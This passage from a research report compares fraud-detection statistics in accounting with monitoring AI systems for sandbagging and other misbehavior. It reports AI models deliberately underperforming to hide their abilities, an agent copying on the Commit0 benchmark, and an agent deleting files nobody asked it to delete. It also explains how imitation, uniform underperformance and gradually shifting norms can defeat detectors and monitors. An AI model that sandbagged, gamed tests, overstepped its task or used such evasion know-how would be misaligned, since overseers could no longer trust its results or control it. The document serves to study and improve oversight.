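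The spending model rejected the hypothesis of no manipulation 53 percent of the time when no spending had been cut, 8 percent of the time after a cut of 3 or 4 percent of assets, and 95 percent of the time after a cut of 10 percent. This is probably because firms in the sample happened to spend about 3.4 percent of assets more than the model predicted, so a cut of roughly that size made their spending look normal. A manager whose firm usually spends more than the model predicts could hide a cut in the same way.

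Tests with the production model rejected innocence 64 percent of the time with no manipulation added, which the study attributes to misspecification. But that rate is almost exactly what one would calculate from the average and standard error of a single random sample, and in a second sample the production model was biased in the opposite direction. An unrepresentative sample may explain much of the 64 percent.

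Comparing the standard errors is fairer. They were 1.2 percent of assets for the modified Jones model, 1.7 percent for production and 2.0 percent for spending. Without any bias, 80 percent power would require manipulations of about 3.0, 4.2 and 5.0 percent of assets. By this measure, real earnings management is harder, but not impossible, to detect.

A better norm helps here too. In the study, adding the previous year's spending to the equation raised power to 80 percent for a cut of only 1 percent of assets. But a patient manager could still cut a little each year, gradually making the misbehavior part of the norm.

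Differences in power also complicate research on whether managers replace one method with the other. If a new rule makes accruals manipulation riskier and researchers then find less manipulation overall, managers may have stopped manipulating or switched to methods that the models detect less well.

### How imitation limits power

An AI system can conceal a capability by behaving like a system that doesn't have it. Suppose that an evaluator wants to tell a strong model that is sandbagging from an honest weak one. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of results. For example, if one model scores below 50 percent on 30 percent of test runs and the other does so on 20 percent, D is at least 0.1. For any test,

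power ≤ false-positive rate + D

If the imitation is perfect, D is zero, and neither this test nor any other analysis of the same results can flag sandbagging models more often than it flags honest weak ones.

Small imperfections in the imitation add up over many answers. If the answers are independent, D for n answers can be up to n times its value for one. With a D of 0.001 per answer, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate has at most 15 percent power on 100 answers. On 1,000 answers, the bound no longer rules out a reliable test.

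The evaluator may also have evidence that the model is strong, such as its size or past results, and should then compare it with an honest strong model, which would score much higher. This outside evidence matters for detecting uniform sandbagging because the norm in DualEval estimates a model's ability from its answers and then checks whether each answer fits that ability. If a model underperforms equally on everything, its estimated ability falls and its wrong answers look normal.

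On a question with difficulty 0 and sharpness 1, a model with ability 2 has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly, so a wrong answer has a residual of −2.7. If consistent underperformance has lowered the estimated ability to 0, the chance is 50 percent and a wrong answer has a residual of only −1. Underperforming on selected questions is easier to detect, because the model still answers other equally hard questions correctly.

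*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied two tests to models prompted to sandbag. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, the first test, which checked how well a model's answers fit together, flagged 90 percent of runs in which models underperformed only on targeted material, but 35 percent of runs in which they underperformed uniformly. The second test, which compared a model's ability on 40 questions with its past ability, flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97 percent of sandbagging runs.

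That is a good result for an evaluator with a record of the model's honest past performance. It is less reassuring if the model is new or was already sandbagging when the evaluator compiled the record. Using two tests also gives an honest model two chances to be wrongly flagged.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the detectors against people trying to defeat them. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic took part. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and a blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had prepared any of them. Each team had three or four people.

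The rules required each sandbagging model to hide at least 10 percentage points of performance on at least one test. The harmless models could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. The blue team could compare each suspect with one trusted reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It could not compare the suspects with one another, because an evaluator would often have only one model to examine.

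In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table gives the probability it assigned to each model being a sandbagger:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
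| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A harmless copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The probabilities it reported probably overstate its confidence, because to win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to a sandbagger and at most 50 percent to a harmless model.

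#### The sandbagger that looked honest

Both sandbagging models resembled a weaker model when they underperformed. One of them, Cedar, made mistakes that looked ordinary, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. Changing the prompt didn't expose Cedar either, because some harmless models improved more than it did. The blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

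Imitation limits a test only if it covers what the test measures, and Cedar resembled a weak model more in its answers than in its activations. Probes trained to recognize deception gave it high scores across many tests, and later analysis found that the scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it was using its full ability. The blue team saw the high scores but did not trust the probes enough to act on them. However, the rules barred the red team from training the models to defeat detectors of internal activity, and an opponent free to do so might have hidden this signal too.

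The probes had less to detect in Oak. The red team had included tasks such as hacking challenges partly because a model can fail them without making any false statement, which may leave a probe for lies with nothing to find. The blue team correctly called Oak a sandbagger in the first phase, but it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging.

#### The harmless models that looked guilty

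The red team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits to provoke false alarms. Baobab's double negatives set off the deception probes, and the blue team noticed this but had no straightforward way to correct for it. An AI tool that reviewed the answers found Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 percent suspicious because it was so close to 50, although any score would have been close to some number.

Yew behaved just like the reference model, which the blue team knew to be harmless. Yet the team found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues explain that the team expected the suspects to be more capable than the reference model. Size can be useful evidence against an imitator, but Yew's extra layers added no ability, so its size supported a false accusation.

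Asking the models directly would have been unreliable. In a later experiment, *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the same reference model 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and it wrongly incriminated itself on 6 of them.

#### Tic-tac-toe

The red team also chose a test on which the reference model was a misleading baseline. The test requires a model to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The small reference model succeeded 97 percent of the time, surprisingly often compared with much larger models such as Mistral Large, from which the red team had made Maple. Anyone who expected a large model to do at least as well as a small one would conclude that Maple was holding back.

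In the first phase, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging on this test at 90 percent for Maple and 80 percent for Baobab, though neither was sandbagging. It gave only 20 percent for Cedar, which was. With a single reference model, the team couldn't estimate how much honest models normally differ on the task. If they often differ by 40 points, a residual of −30 is weak evidence of sandbagging.

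#### What training changed

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on one correct demonstration of a task and measured how much they improved. Cedar improved strongly on many tests, which exposed it. The results for Maple made the team less suspicious of it, but Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking challenges. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking, and the team wrongly cleared it of sandbagging. Later analysis found that training on hacking challenges would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although Oak was hiding only 13. The gain would probably have exposed Oak, but it would have been a poor estimate of how much Oak was sandbagging.

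#### How much the game proves

An earlier practice game used five simpler models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the harmless models. This suggests that better imitation and distracting habits made the final game harder.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models in all and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. Guessing by coin toss would get at most one of five models right 19 percent of the time, so the first-phase score doesn't show that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing. The particular failures are better evidence, especially the team's suspicion of a copy of its own reference model.

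Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model. The red team had built the behavior in, so neither model had to reason about when to underperform. A model that decided this for itself might leave clues in its written reasoning or resist attempts to bring out its abilities.

### A pattern in the answer letters

Models that underperform when told to may leave more obvious traces. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a test from psychology, in which someone faking memory loss may score worse than chance on multiple-choice questions because avoiding the right answer requires knowing it. The small models in the study did not score below chance when prompted to underperform, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, began choosing options E and F unusually often.

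The pattern might have come from the benchmark, if tempting wrong answers tended to appear at those letters. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, checked this by rotating the options. For example, a rotation of three places moves the option at A to D and the one at J to C. Three small models each answered 2,000 ten-option questions under honest and sandbagging instructions, with the options in their original order and again after a rotation, for a total of 24,000 responses.

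Only Llama-3-8B complied with the sandbagging instruction. Its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent, while the other two models lost less than 3 points each. To measure how evenly the model used the ten letters, Cacioli calculated

entropy = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 10

where pᵢ is the share of answers at letter i. Entropy is 1 if the model uses every letter equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. It fell from 0.972 under honest instructions to 0.681 under sandbagging.

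Under sandbagging, Llama-3-8B chose E for 51.2 percent of questions in the original order and 49.9 percent after the rotation, even though different answers were then at E. It got 72.1 percent of questions right when the correct answer was at E, but 4.3 percent when it was at A. The model was therefore relying heavily on position, but content seems to have had some influence, since the model chose E more often when E was correct.

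Cacioli's planned main test did not confirm a fixed rule for each question. The model gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3 percent of questions, below the 50 percent threshold Cacioli had set in advance. The evidence for a preference comes from the overall distribution of letters, which hardly changed. D was 0.025 between the two orders, compared with 0.481 between honest and sandbagging answers.

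An evaluator could detect a difference that large with few questions. Suppose an honest model chooses E 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator flags any model that chooses E on at least 6 of 20 questions. If answers are independent, this test would flag about 1 percent of honest models and 98 percent of models that choose E half the time. But the evaluator would have to know which letter to count, or use a test such as entropy that covers every letter.

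The pattern also depends on the instruction. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, tried several on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Instruction | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Entropy, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Entropy, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.971 | 40.8% | 0.983 |
| Vague instruction to do worse | 29.9% | 0.922 | 32.6% | 0.921 |
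| Sandbag | 21.7% | 0.696 | 22.3% | 0.597 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | 18.5% | 0.502 |

The vague instruction lowered both models' scores by more than 8 points, but entropy stayed above 0.90, Cacioli's cutoff for suspicion. A request to imitate a weaker model produced the strongest pattern of the four, so these models were much worse at imitation than Cedar. A more capable model could choose wrong answers without favoring any letter, and Cacioli warns that the signal may weaken as models become more sophisticated. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

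Low entropy can also have causes other than sandbagging. When Cacioli gave the two Llama models the answer format without any question, both chose the letter I every time. A formatting fault that dropped the questions from a test could look like extreme sandbagging. Entropy stayed above 0.90 when the models were given a nonsense question with real options, but nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts would cause a false alarm.

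## How often a flag is right: base rates, error costs and proven cases

When misbehavior is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if no system tries to evade it, because the small share of innocent sessions it flags by mistake can outnumber all the guilty ones.

Suppose that a developer monitors a million sessions and that 100 of them involve misbehavior. The base rate, or the share of all cases in which misbehavior occurs, is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor has 80 percent power and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flags 80 of the misbehaving sessions and 9,999 of the innocent ones. Only 80 of about 10,080 flags are right, or 0.8 percent. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, with π as the base rate:

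share of flags that are right = π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

For half the flags to be right, the monitor could flag only about 80 innocent sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent. More power would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 misbehaving sessions at the original 1 percent false-positive rate would still be right in only 1 percent of its flags.

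Showing that a false-positive rate is this low also takes a lot of data. If a monitor flags none of n innocent test sessions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.008 percent would take 37,500 innocent sessions with no flags. Even the largest tests of functional attribution, with 313 normal prompts, could at best show a rate below about 1 percent.

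A session that the monitor doesn't flag has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of involving misbehavior, but the chance was already only 1 in 10,000 before the monitor checked it.

### From AUROC to false alarms

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. To convert it into power, suppose that innocent and misbehaving sessions both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random misbehaving score and a random innocent one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

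AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and power = Φ(d − z)

where z is the threshold, which is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An AUROC of 0.85 implies that d is 1.47, and power is Φ(−0.86), or about 20 percent. A detector that ranks 85 percent of pairs correctly would therefore miss four-fifths of the misbehavior at this threshold.

For the invented million sessions, the same calculation gives:

| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at a 0.01% false-positive rate | Share of flags that are right at 0.01% |
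|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% | 43% |

Many of the activation detectors described earlier had AUROCs below 0.95. Real scores may not follow the normal curves the table assumes. A detector can catch more misbehavior at a strict threshold than the table implies if some misbehavior produces extreme scores, but it will catch less if a few innocent sessions also have extreme scores.

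### Computer security's experience

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for a hypothetical computer network with a couple of dozen users. Each day the network logs a million records and suffers two attacks, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of a detector's alarms would be correct if it caught every attack, and 58 percent would be correct if it caught 70 percent of attacks.

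If ten records count as one event, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. A security officer could in principle check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

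Axelsson then compared these requirements with published test results. All the anomaly detection results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for patterns typical of known attacks, came close to the requirement, but signature detectors did much worse on attacks new to them. The evidence on anomaly detection came from a single study, and Axelsson assumed the number of attacks per day. Still, the base rate would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

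Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why working networks still rarely used machine learning to find anomalies, despite extensive research. One reason was the harm done by errors. A bad product recommendation does a shop very little harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and researchers had little realistic data on which to test their detectors. Even when an alarm was correct, the analyst learned only that some traffic was unusual, not whether it was an attack. Sommer and Paxson recommended building detectors for narrowly defined threats. A monitor that compared each Bausch and Lomb distributor's purchases with its usual ones would have been narrow in this way.

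Another response is to wait for further alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes such waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes the system useless.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 agents misbehaves in every session, and the monitor again has 80 percent power and a 1 percent false-positive rate. If errors are independent across sessions, each flag multiplies the odds that an agent is misbehaving by 80. The probability is 0.8 percent after one flag, 39 percent after two in a row, and 98 percent after three. But false alarms often share a cause. If an innocent agent always gets the hard tasks and the norm doesn't account for difficulty, the second and third flags add almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for more flags also gives a misbehaving agent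 more time to do harm.

### What security experts expect for AI

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and digital investigation about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. In their chapter on behavior, which draws on three of the interviews, they conclude that anomaly detection is the most practical method. One of the three experts called it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before.

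An engineer interviewed for another chapter was less hopeful. The engineer recalled years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser activity automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better. The expert who favored anomaly detection acknowledged that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity.

All three experts on behavior doubted that timing would expose an AI system, since it could keep human working hours or split a task into steps done at an ordinary pace. They had more confidence in signs from what the system produces. One sign would be doing far more than the task requires, such as disguising a whole program where a human attacker might disguise one function. Another would be using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

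Both signs are residuals, because they compare a system's effort or skill with the level expected for the task. Both can also have an innocent explanation. Being thorough is easy for a capable agent, so it may do more than necessary on legitimate work too.

These are expert opinions, not test results. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI system to check them against. They also report that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so even a rough base rate is missing.

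### Residuals on proven cases

Accounting researchers can test their methods on known offenders. One of Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney's 1995 samples consisted of firms that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. The modified Jones model detected these cases best, but the sample covered only 32 firms and 56 firm-years.

In *Do Models of Discretionary Accruals Detect Actual Cases of Fraudulent and Restated Earnings?* (2008), Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez used a larger sample. They tested ten measures on 188 firm-years from 118 firms that the SEC had charged with fraud, including Enron, HealthSouth and Xerox, and compared these with tens of thousands of other firm-years. The figures here come from a 2007 manuscript of the paper. Its first author is Keith Jones, not Jennifer Jones, who devised the Jones model.

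About 27 percent of the fraudulent firm-years had negative residuals under the Jones model, as if the firms had understated their earnings. Enron and HealthSouth were among these firms. Yet every firm had overstated its income, and the frauds should have been easy to detect. Where the researchers could find corrected figures, the overstatement averaged 14 percent of assets, with a median of 4.4 percent.

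The share of negative residuals rose to 39 percent with performance matching, which is unsurprising because matching adds noise and can subtract part of the manipulation.

The average residual was still higher among the fraudulent firms on every measure, so residuals contain some information about fraud. Jones and colleagues then ran regressions that controlled for size, debt, type of auditor, earnings and cash flow. The Jones, modified Jones and matched residuals were no longer significantly associated with fraud, but total accruals were.

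That result is hard to interpret because total accruals are earnings minus cash flow, and the regressions already included both. The three variables would have been perfectly redundant if the researchers had not capped extreme values. The negative residuals are better evidence of the models' weakness because they don't depend on these controls.

#### Measures that did better

A measure based on work by Dechow and Dichev (2002) had the strongest association with fraud. It predicts a firm's short-term accruals (ΔWC, the change in working capital) from its operating cash flow (CFO) in three consecutive years:

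ΔWCₜ = β₀ + β₁ CFOₜ₋₁ + β₂ CFOₜ + β₃ CFOₜ₊₁ + εₜ

An honest sale on credit usually brings in cash the next year, so the equation can account for the accrual. A fake sale never brings in cash, so it leaves a residual. But the measure requires the following year's cash flow, so an auditor can't use it while the accounts are still new.

Messod Beneish's score also did better than the Jones residuals. It combines eight indicators, such as rapid sales growth and unpaid customer bills that grow faster than sales. Beneish chose the weights by comparing known manipulators with other firms, so the score is closer to a signature than to a norm for innocent behavior. Its better performance agrees with the security engineer's experience, though a score based on past manipulators may miss new kinds of manipulation.

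Jones and colleagues also examined 25 firm-years that firms had restated without any accusation of fraud. The average correction was only 1.4 percent of assets. Only Dechow and Dichev's measure and a close variant had a significant positive association with these restatements. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that these two measures can detect small manipulations and that the others cannot.

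#### Why proven cases are unusual

A test can do better or worse on proven cases than on manipulation in general. The SEC can't investigate every firm, so it is more likely to pursue large or conspicuous frauds. If unusual accruals help it choose its targets, as they would with the screening model Lewis described in 2012, a sample of its cases will exaggerate how well accruals detect fraud. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) warns of the same general problem in samples of firms that shareholders have sued or that have restated their accounts.

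Researchers also need several years of data on each firm, which excludes many new and failed ones. Feng and colleagues began with 1,554 SEC cases and dropped 938 for lack of data. The remaining firms may be easier or harder to catch than those excluded.

"Proven" may be too strong a word, because the accused firms typically neither admit nor deny guilt. Some of the supposedly honest firms may also be manipulators that nobody has caught, so some apparent false positives may be correct flags.

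Known cases of AI misbehavior have similar biases. People found the copying on Commit0 because a residual-based tool pointed to it, so we can't use that case to estimate how much copying the tool would miss.

### What each error costs

Feng and colleagues argue that accounting researchers worry too much about false positives. A false finding can embarrass a researcher and a journal, so researchers keep modifying their models to avoid one. Auditors have different priorities. Investors rarely sue them over understated earnings, but missing a large overstatement can be very expensive. Checking an innocent firm may take only some extra analysis.

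The best threshold should therefore depend on the cost of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm. Following earlier work, Feng and colleagues assumed that 1 to 4 percent of firms commit fraud and that missing one costs 10 to 50 times as much as a false alarm. This range is based partly on Beneish's calculation of an investor's losses. Shares lost about 40 percent of their value in the quarter when a manipulation came to light. Wrongly avoiding an honest firm's shares costs the investor an ordinary return of 1 or 2 percent, so a miss is 20 to 40 times as costly.

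One study compared the usual accruals models with its own "EM-score", which combines operating accruals, which exclude depreciation, and five warning signs, such as a fall in the provision for bad debts. The sample contained 573 firms that the SEC said had overstated earnings, each matched with five others of similar size in the same industry and year. On average, the accruals models missed 84 percent of the firms the SEC had identified and flagged 7 percent of the others. The EM-score missed about 25 percent but flagged about 55 percent of the others.

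The accruals models classified about 90 percent of firms correctly, compared with 45 percent for the EM-score. But accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. If 2 percent of firms are manipulators, a test that never flags any firm is 98 percent accurate.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the EM-score is more useful in practice, but their published cost formula swaps the two error rates. It multiplies the share of fraudulent firms by the false-positive rate, and the share of honest firms by the miss rate. In several of their results, the threshold also became stricter as the assigned cost of a miss rose, when it should have become looser. The thresholds they report may therefore not minimize cost.

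The error rates at those thresholds are still informative. With a 2 percent base rate, the modified Jones model caught 24.5 percent of manipulators and flagged 11.5 percent of other firms. The EM-score caught 75 percent and flagged 51.8 percent. Combining each miss with the fraudulent firms and each false alarm with the honest ones gives these costs per 100 firms, where one false alarm costs 1:

| | Share of flags that are right | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 30 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
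|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | No flags | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Modified Jones | 4.2% | 26 | 57 | 87 |
| EM-score | 2.9% | 56 | 66 | 76 |

The EM-score is the cheapest option only if a miss costs more than about 39 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs less than about 23 times as much, flagging nobody is cheaper than using either test at these thresholds. Feng and colleagues are right that costs should determine the threshold, but their figures do not show that the EM-score is better across the whole range they consider. They also appear to have tested the score on the same firms they used to fit it, which would make it look better than it is.

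### Review and accusation

The same reasoning gives a rule for acting on a flag. If failing to act on a guilty case costs R times as much as acting on an innocent one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above

1 / (1 + R)

That is about 2 percent when R is 50, and about 91 percent when R is 0.1, where acting wrongly is ten times worse than failing to act.

Sending a session for review usually has a high R. In the invented example with a million sessions, suppose each review costs $5. Reviewing all 10,080 flagged sessions costs $50,400, or $630 for each of the 80 misbehaving ones. The reviews are worth paying for if catching a misbehaving session prevents more than $630 of harm, even though over 99 percent of the flags are wrong. A reviewer would find one misbehaving session in every 126 flagged ones, compared with one in 10,000 chosen at random.

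This assumes that reviewers stay alert after reading a hundred innocent sessions in a row, which Axelsson would doubt. Bollinger and colleagues heard a related concern that people check agents' work less critically as they come to rely on it.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they report 90 percent of the misbehaving sessions they read and 1 percent of the innocent ones, they will report 72 misbehaving sessions and 100 innocent ones, so most of the reported sessions would be innocent even after two checks. For 91 percent of the reported sessions to be misbehaving, the reviewers could wrongly report only about 7 of the 9,999 innocent sessions they read.

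Accusing a model of sandbagging has a lower R, since a false accusation could delay a useful model, damage its developer's reputation, or lead to unnecessary retraining. The relevant base rate is the share of models that sandbag, which nobody knows. If it were 5 percent, and a test had 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate, only 46 percent of the accused models would be sandbagging. To reach 91 percent with the same power, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4 percent.

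## Standards for behavioral monitoring

A stricter threshold makes accusations more reliable but misses more manipulation. Accounting researchers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by using more information than the size of one residual.

### Accruals that come back

Inflated accruals have to reverse. For example, if a firm records $10 million of false sales in December, its accruals rise by $10 million, then fall by $10 million the next year when the firm writes off the unpaid bills.

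Dechow, Hutton, Kim and Sloan (2012) based a test on this property. The usual comparison has one indicator, PART, for the year in which managers had a motive. A simple reversal test adds another, here called NEXT, for the year in which the researcher expects the manipulation to unwind:

DA = α + β₁ PART + β₂ NEXT + ε

If managers inflated accruals by m, β₁ is m and β₂ is −m, so β₁ − β₂ is 2m. Subtracting the estimates multiplies the noise by √2 if their errors are independent, so the signal grows by a factor of 1.41 relative to the noise. In the earlier example, with 100 firms, a 2 percent manipulation and a 10 percent spread, power rises from 64 to 88 percent, a relative gain of 38 percent. Dechow, Hutton and colleagues report a gain of around 40 percent. Performance matching lowered power to 41 percent because it adds the same noise without doubling the signal.

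The reversal test also removes the effect of innocent causes that persist. If growth raises a firm's accruals by 3 percent of assets in both years, the 3 percent cancels out. But the test doubles the bias from innocent causes that reverse. For example, a customer who pays late raises accruals in one year and lowers them in the next, which biases the test if suspected firms have more such customers.

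The researcher must also predict when the reversal will come. If it comes later than expected, β₂ is zero, the signal is only m, and power in the example drops to 41 percent. The UK study *Detecting Earnings Management* likewise found that models allowing for reversal lost power when the reversal did not come the next year. *Accrual reversals and cash conversion* (Bloomfield, Gerakos and Kovrijnykh, 2015) found that accruals were consistent with full reversal within one year at 73 percent of firms, and within three years at 95 percent. However, the SEC was more likely to have taken action against firms whose accruals reversed slowly, perhaps because their managers had delayed write-offs. A test that assumes reversal within a year may therefore work worst on the firms it is meant to detect.

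How an accrual reverses is also informative. Bloomfield and colleagues found that, among firms whose accruals reversed within a year, an unexpected dollar of accruals became an average of 95 cents of cash the next year. Firms whose accruals turned into cash more quickly and completely were less likely to face SEC action. This would be expected if false sales end in write-offs, but honest sales to customers who go bankrupt also end in write-offs.

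Other researchers look for patterns across years or activities. In *Performance shocks and misreporting*, Gerakos and Kovrijnykh show that misreporting should produce a negative correlation between a firm's unexplained earnings two years apart. They found a significant negative correlation in 27 percent of firms. *A Simple Approach to Better Distinguish Real Earnings Manipulation from Strategy Changes* (2020) combines deviations in several activities. If a firm does several unusual things at once that all raise this year's income, manipulation is a more likely explanation than a new strategy.

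### Averaging over several norms

A residual can be large because the researcher chose the wrong norm. In *Accounting for uncertainty*, Breuer and Schütt (2021) fit several models of normal accruals and give more weight to those that better predict cases left out of the fitting. Each model produces a range of plausible accruals instead of a single figure, and the weighted average of these ranges is the norm. Some of the models give each firm its own coefficients. If a firm has few years of data, the method pulls its coefficients toward those of other firms.

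The combined range widens when the models' predictions differ, because the combined variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their predictions. Suppose an AI agent uses 52 commands in a session (all numbers are invented). One model predicts 30 with a standard deviation of 8, so the session is 2.75 standard deviations above its prediction. Another model, which also takes the programming language as an input, predicts 45 with the same standard deviation. With equal weights, the combined prediction is 37.5 with a standard deviation of about 11, and the session is only about 1.3 standard deviations above it.

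Breuer and Schütt tested the method on simulated samples of 20,000 firm-years, adding small manipulations to 5 percent of the cases. When normal accruals followed a different pattern in each firm, the standard industry model had 34 percent power and the averaged model had 92 percent. In the same setting, averaging reduced the false positive rate from 13.2 to 2.4 percent among firms with six years of data or less. When the industry model was correct, it had 59 percent power and the averaged model had 60 percent.

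These simulations favored averaging because the candidates included the true models. When other simulations left the true models out, averaging still produced fewer false positives among firms with uncertain predictions. On real accounts, the two versions of the modified Jones model together received 0.5 percent of the weight among 14 candidates, a poor result for such a widely used model. But averaging can't account for a cause that every candidate omits. It can also give a model more weight for predicting manipulation, if managers manipulate in the same way every year.

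### Making an AI system's behavior reverse

An AI system that inflates its score need not score lower later. But a developer can change the conditions and check whether the behavior changes as expected under manipulation. Rerunning Commit0 without the project history was one such test, and the training on correct demonstrations that exposed Cedar in the auditing game was another.

| Change | Prediction if the system is manipulating | Prediction if it is innocent | Possible complication |
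|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in the task | An inflated score falls | The score stays about the same | The fix may also make honest work harder |
| Remove the benefit of a low score | A sandbagged score rises | The score stays low | The model may not believe that the benefit is gone |
| Train the model on a few correct answers | Hidden ability appears quickly | The score improves slowly | Some honest models also learn quickly |

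Testing the same system on the same tasks before and after a change rules out most innocent causes that stay constant, such as task difficulty. The developer should also make the same change for a comparison system, in case it affects all systems.

A follow-up test can make a weak accusation much stronger. In the earlier invented example, only 46 percent of the models accused of sandbagging were guilty. If a follow-up test gives a result that is 12 times as likely from a sandbagging model as from an honest one, the probability that the accused model is guilty rises to 91 percent. This assumes that the two tests don't share a source of error.

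Researchers have begun to develop such follow-ups for AI. *Model Incrimination* starts from the idea that a worrying action may come from confusion, and provides six settings in which investigators can practice finding the cause. The investigators begin by listing possible explanations. Anthropic's CHIVE system finds unexpected behavior in transcripts, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behavior changes. It also writes an explanation of each behavior. Anthropic calls these explanations "often compelling" but does not treat them as ground truth, so it uses the measured effects of the edits for evaluation.

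The methods are still limited. *Why did my model do that* reports that investigators can sometimes find a simple, decisive cause, but that this is much harder in complex settings. Outside the laboratory, investigators may have only a record of what happened. In an example from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), an agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, which could reflect a conflicting goal or a misunderstood instruction. The study instructs its classifier to label uncertain cases as ordinary error, which reduces false positives but will also miss some real scheming.

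### Eight standards

The following standards would let an outsider judge an AI monitor's power and false-positive rate. They are inferences from the evidence in accounting and AI, and no regulator or professional body has adopted them.

1. Declare the norm and its reference population. The AcMAS monitor flagged every uncompromised agent when its norm came from a different kind of task. A developer should state which sessions, system versions and dates the norm covers, and how often it changes. Keeping a copy of the original norm helps reveal misbehavior that grows too slowly for an updated norm to show.

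2. Measure false positives in unusual innocent groups as well as random samples. The modified Jones model flagged 94 percent of samples of slow-growing firms in the tests by Collins and colleagues. Shuffled data can reveal only some errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) searches for kinds of question on which language models fail unusually often, and checks the search by shuffling the failures so that any pattern it finds must be false. In one setting, the search found a false pattern in 22.6 percent of shuffles, or 8.4 percent after a check on separate questions. But shuffling also breaks the link between failures and any omitted cause, so it can't replace tests on real, unusual groups.

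3. Publish power curves from seeded manipulations of different sizes, frequencies and kinds. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) planted patterns in artificial market data. Its audit had high power against strong, common patterns, but it detected the weakest and rarest only 4.8 percent of the time, no better than its 5 percent error rate. In the UK study, revised models of cash flow and spending improved on the originals when seeded manipulation did not reverse, but did worse when it did.

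4. Match only on quantities the system cannot choose. Otherwise a manager who inflates profits, or a model that lowers its general test score, also changes the comparison case and hides part of the manipulation.

5. Report the smallest detectable effect with every "nothing found." With a spread of 10 percent of assets, a test on 100 firms has 80 percent power only against manipulations of about 2.5 percent or more. To support the claim that any manipulation is small, an auditor can use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming an effect of at least a stated size and asks whether the data rule it out. A false positive then means wrongly clearing a system. *Overcoming model uncertainty* (2024) found that averaging over models kept this error closer to its intended rate than using a wrong model did.

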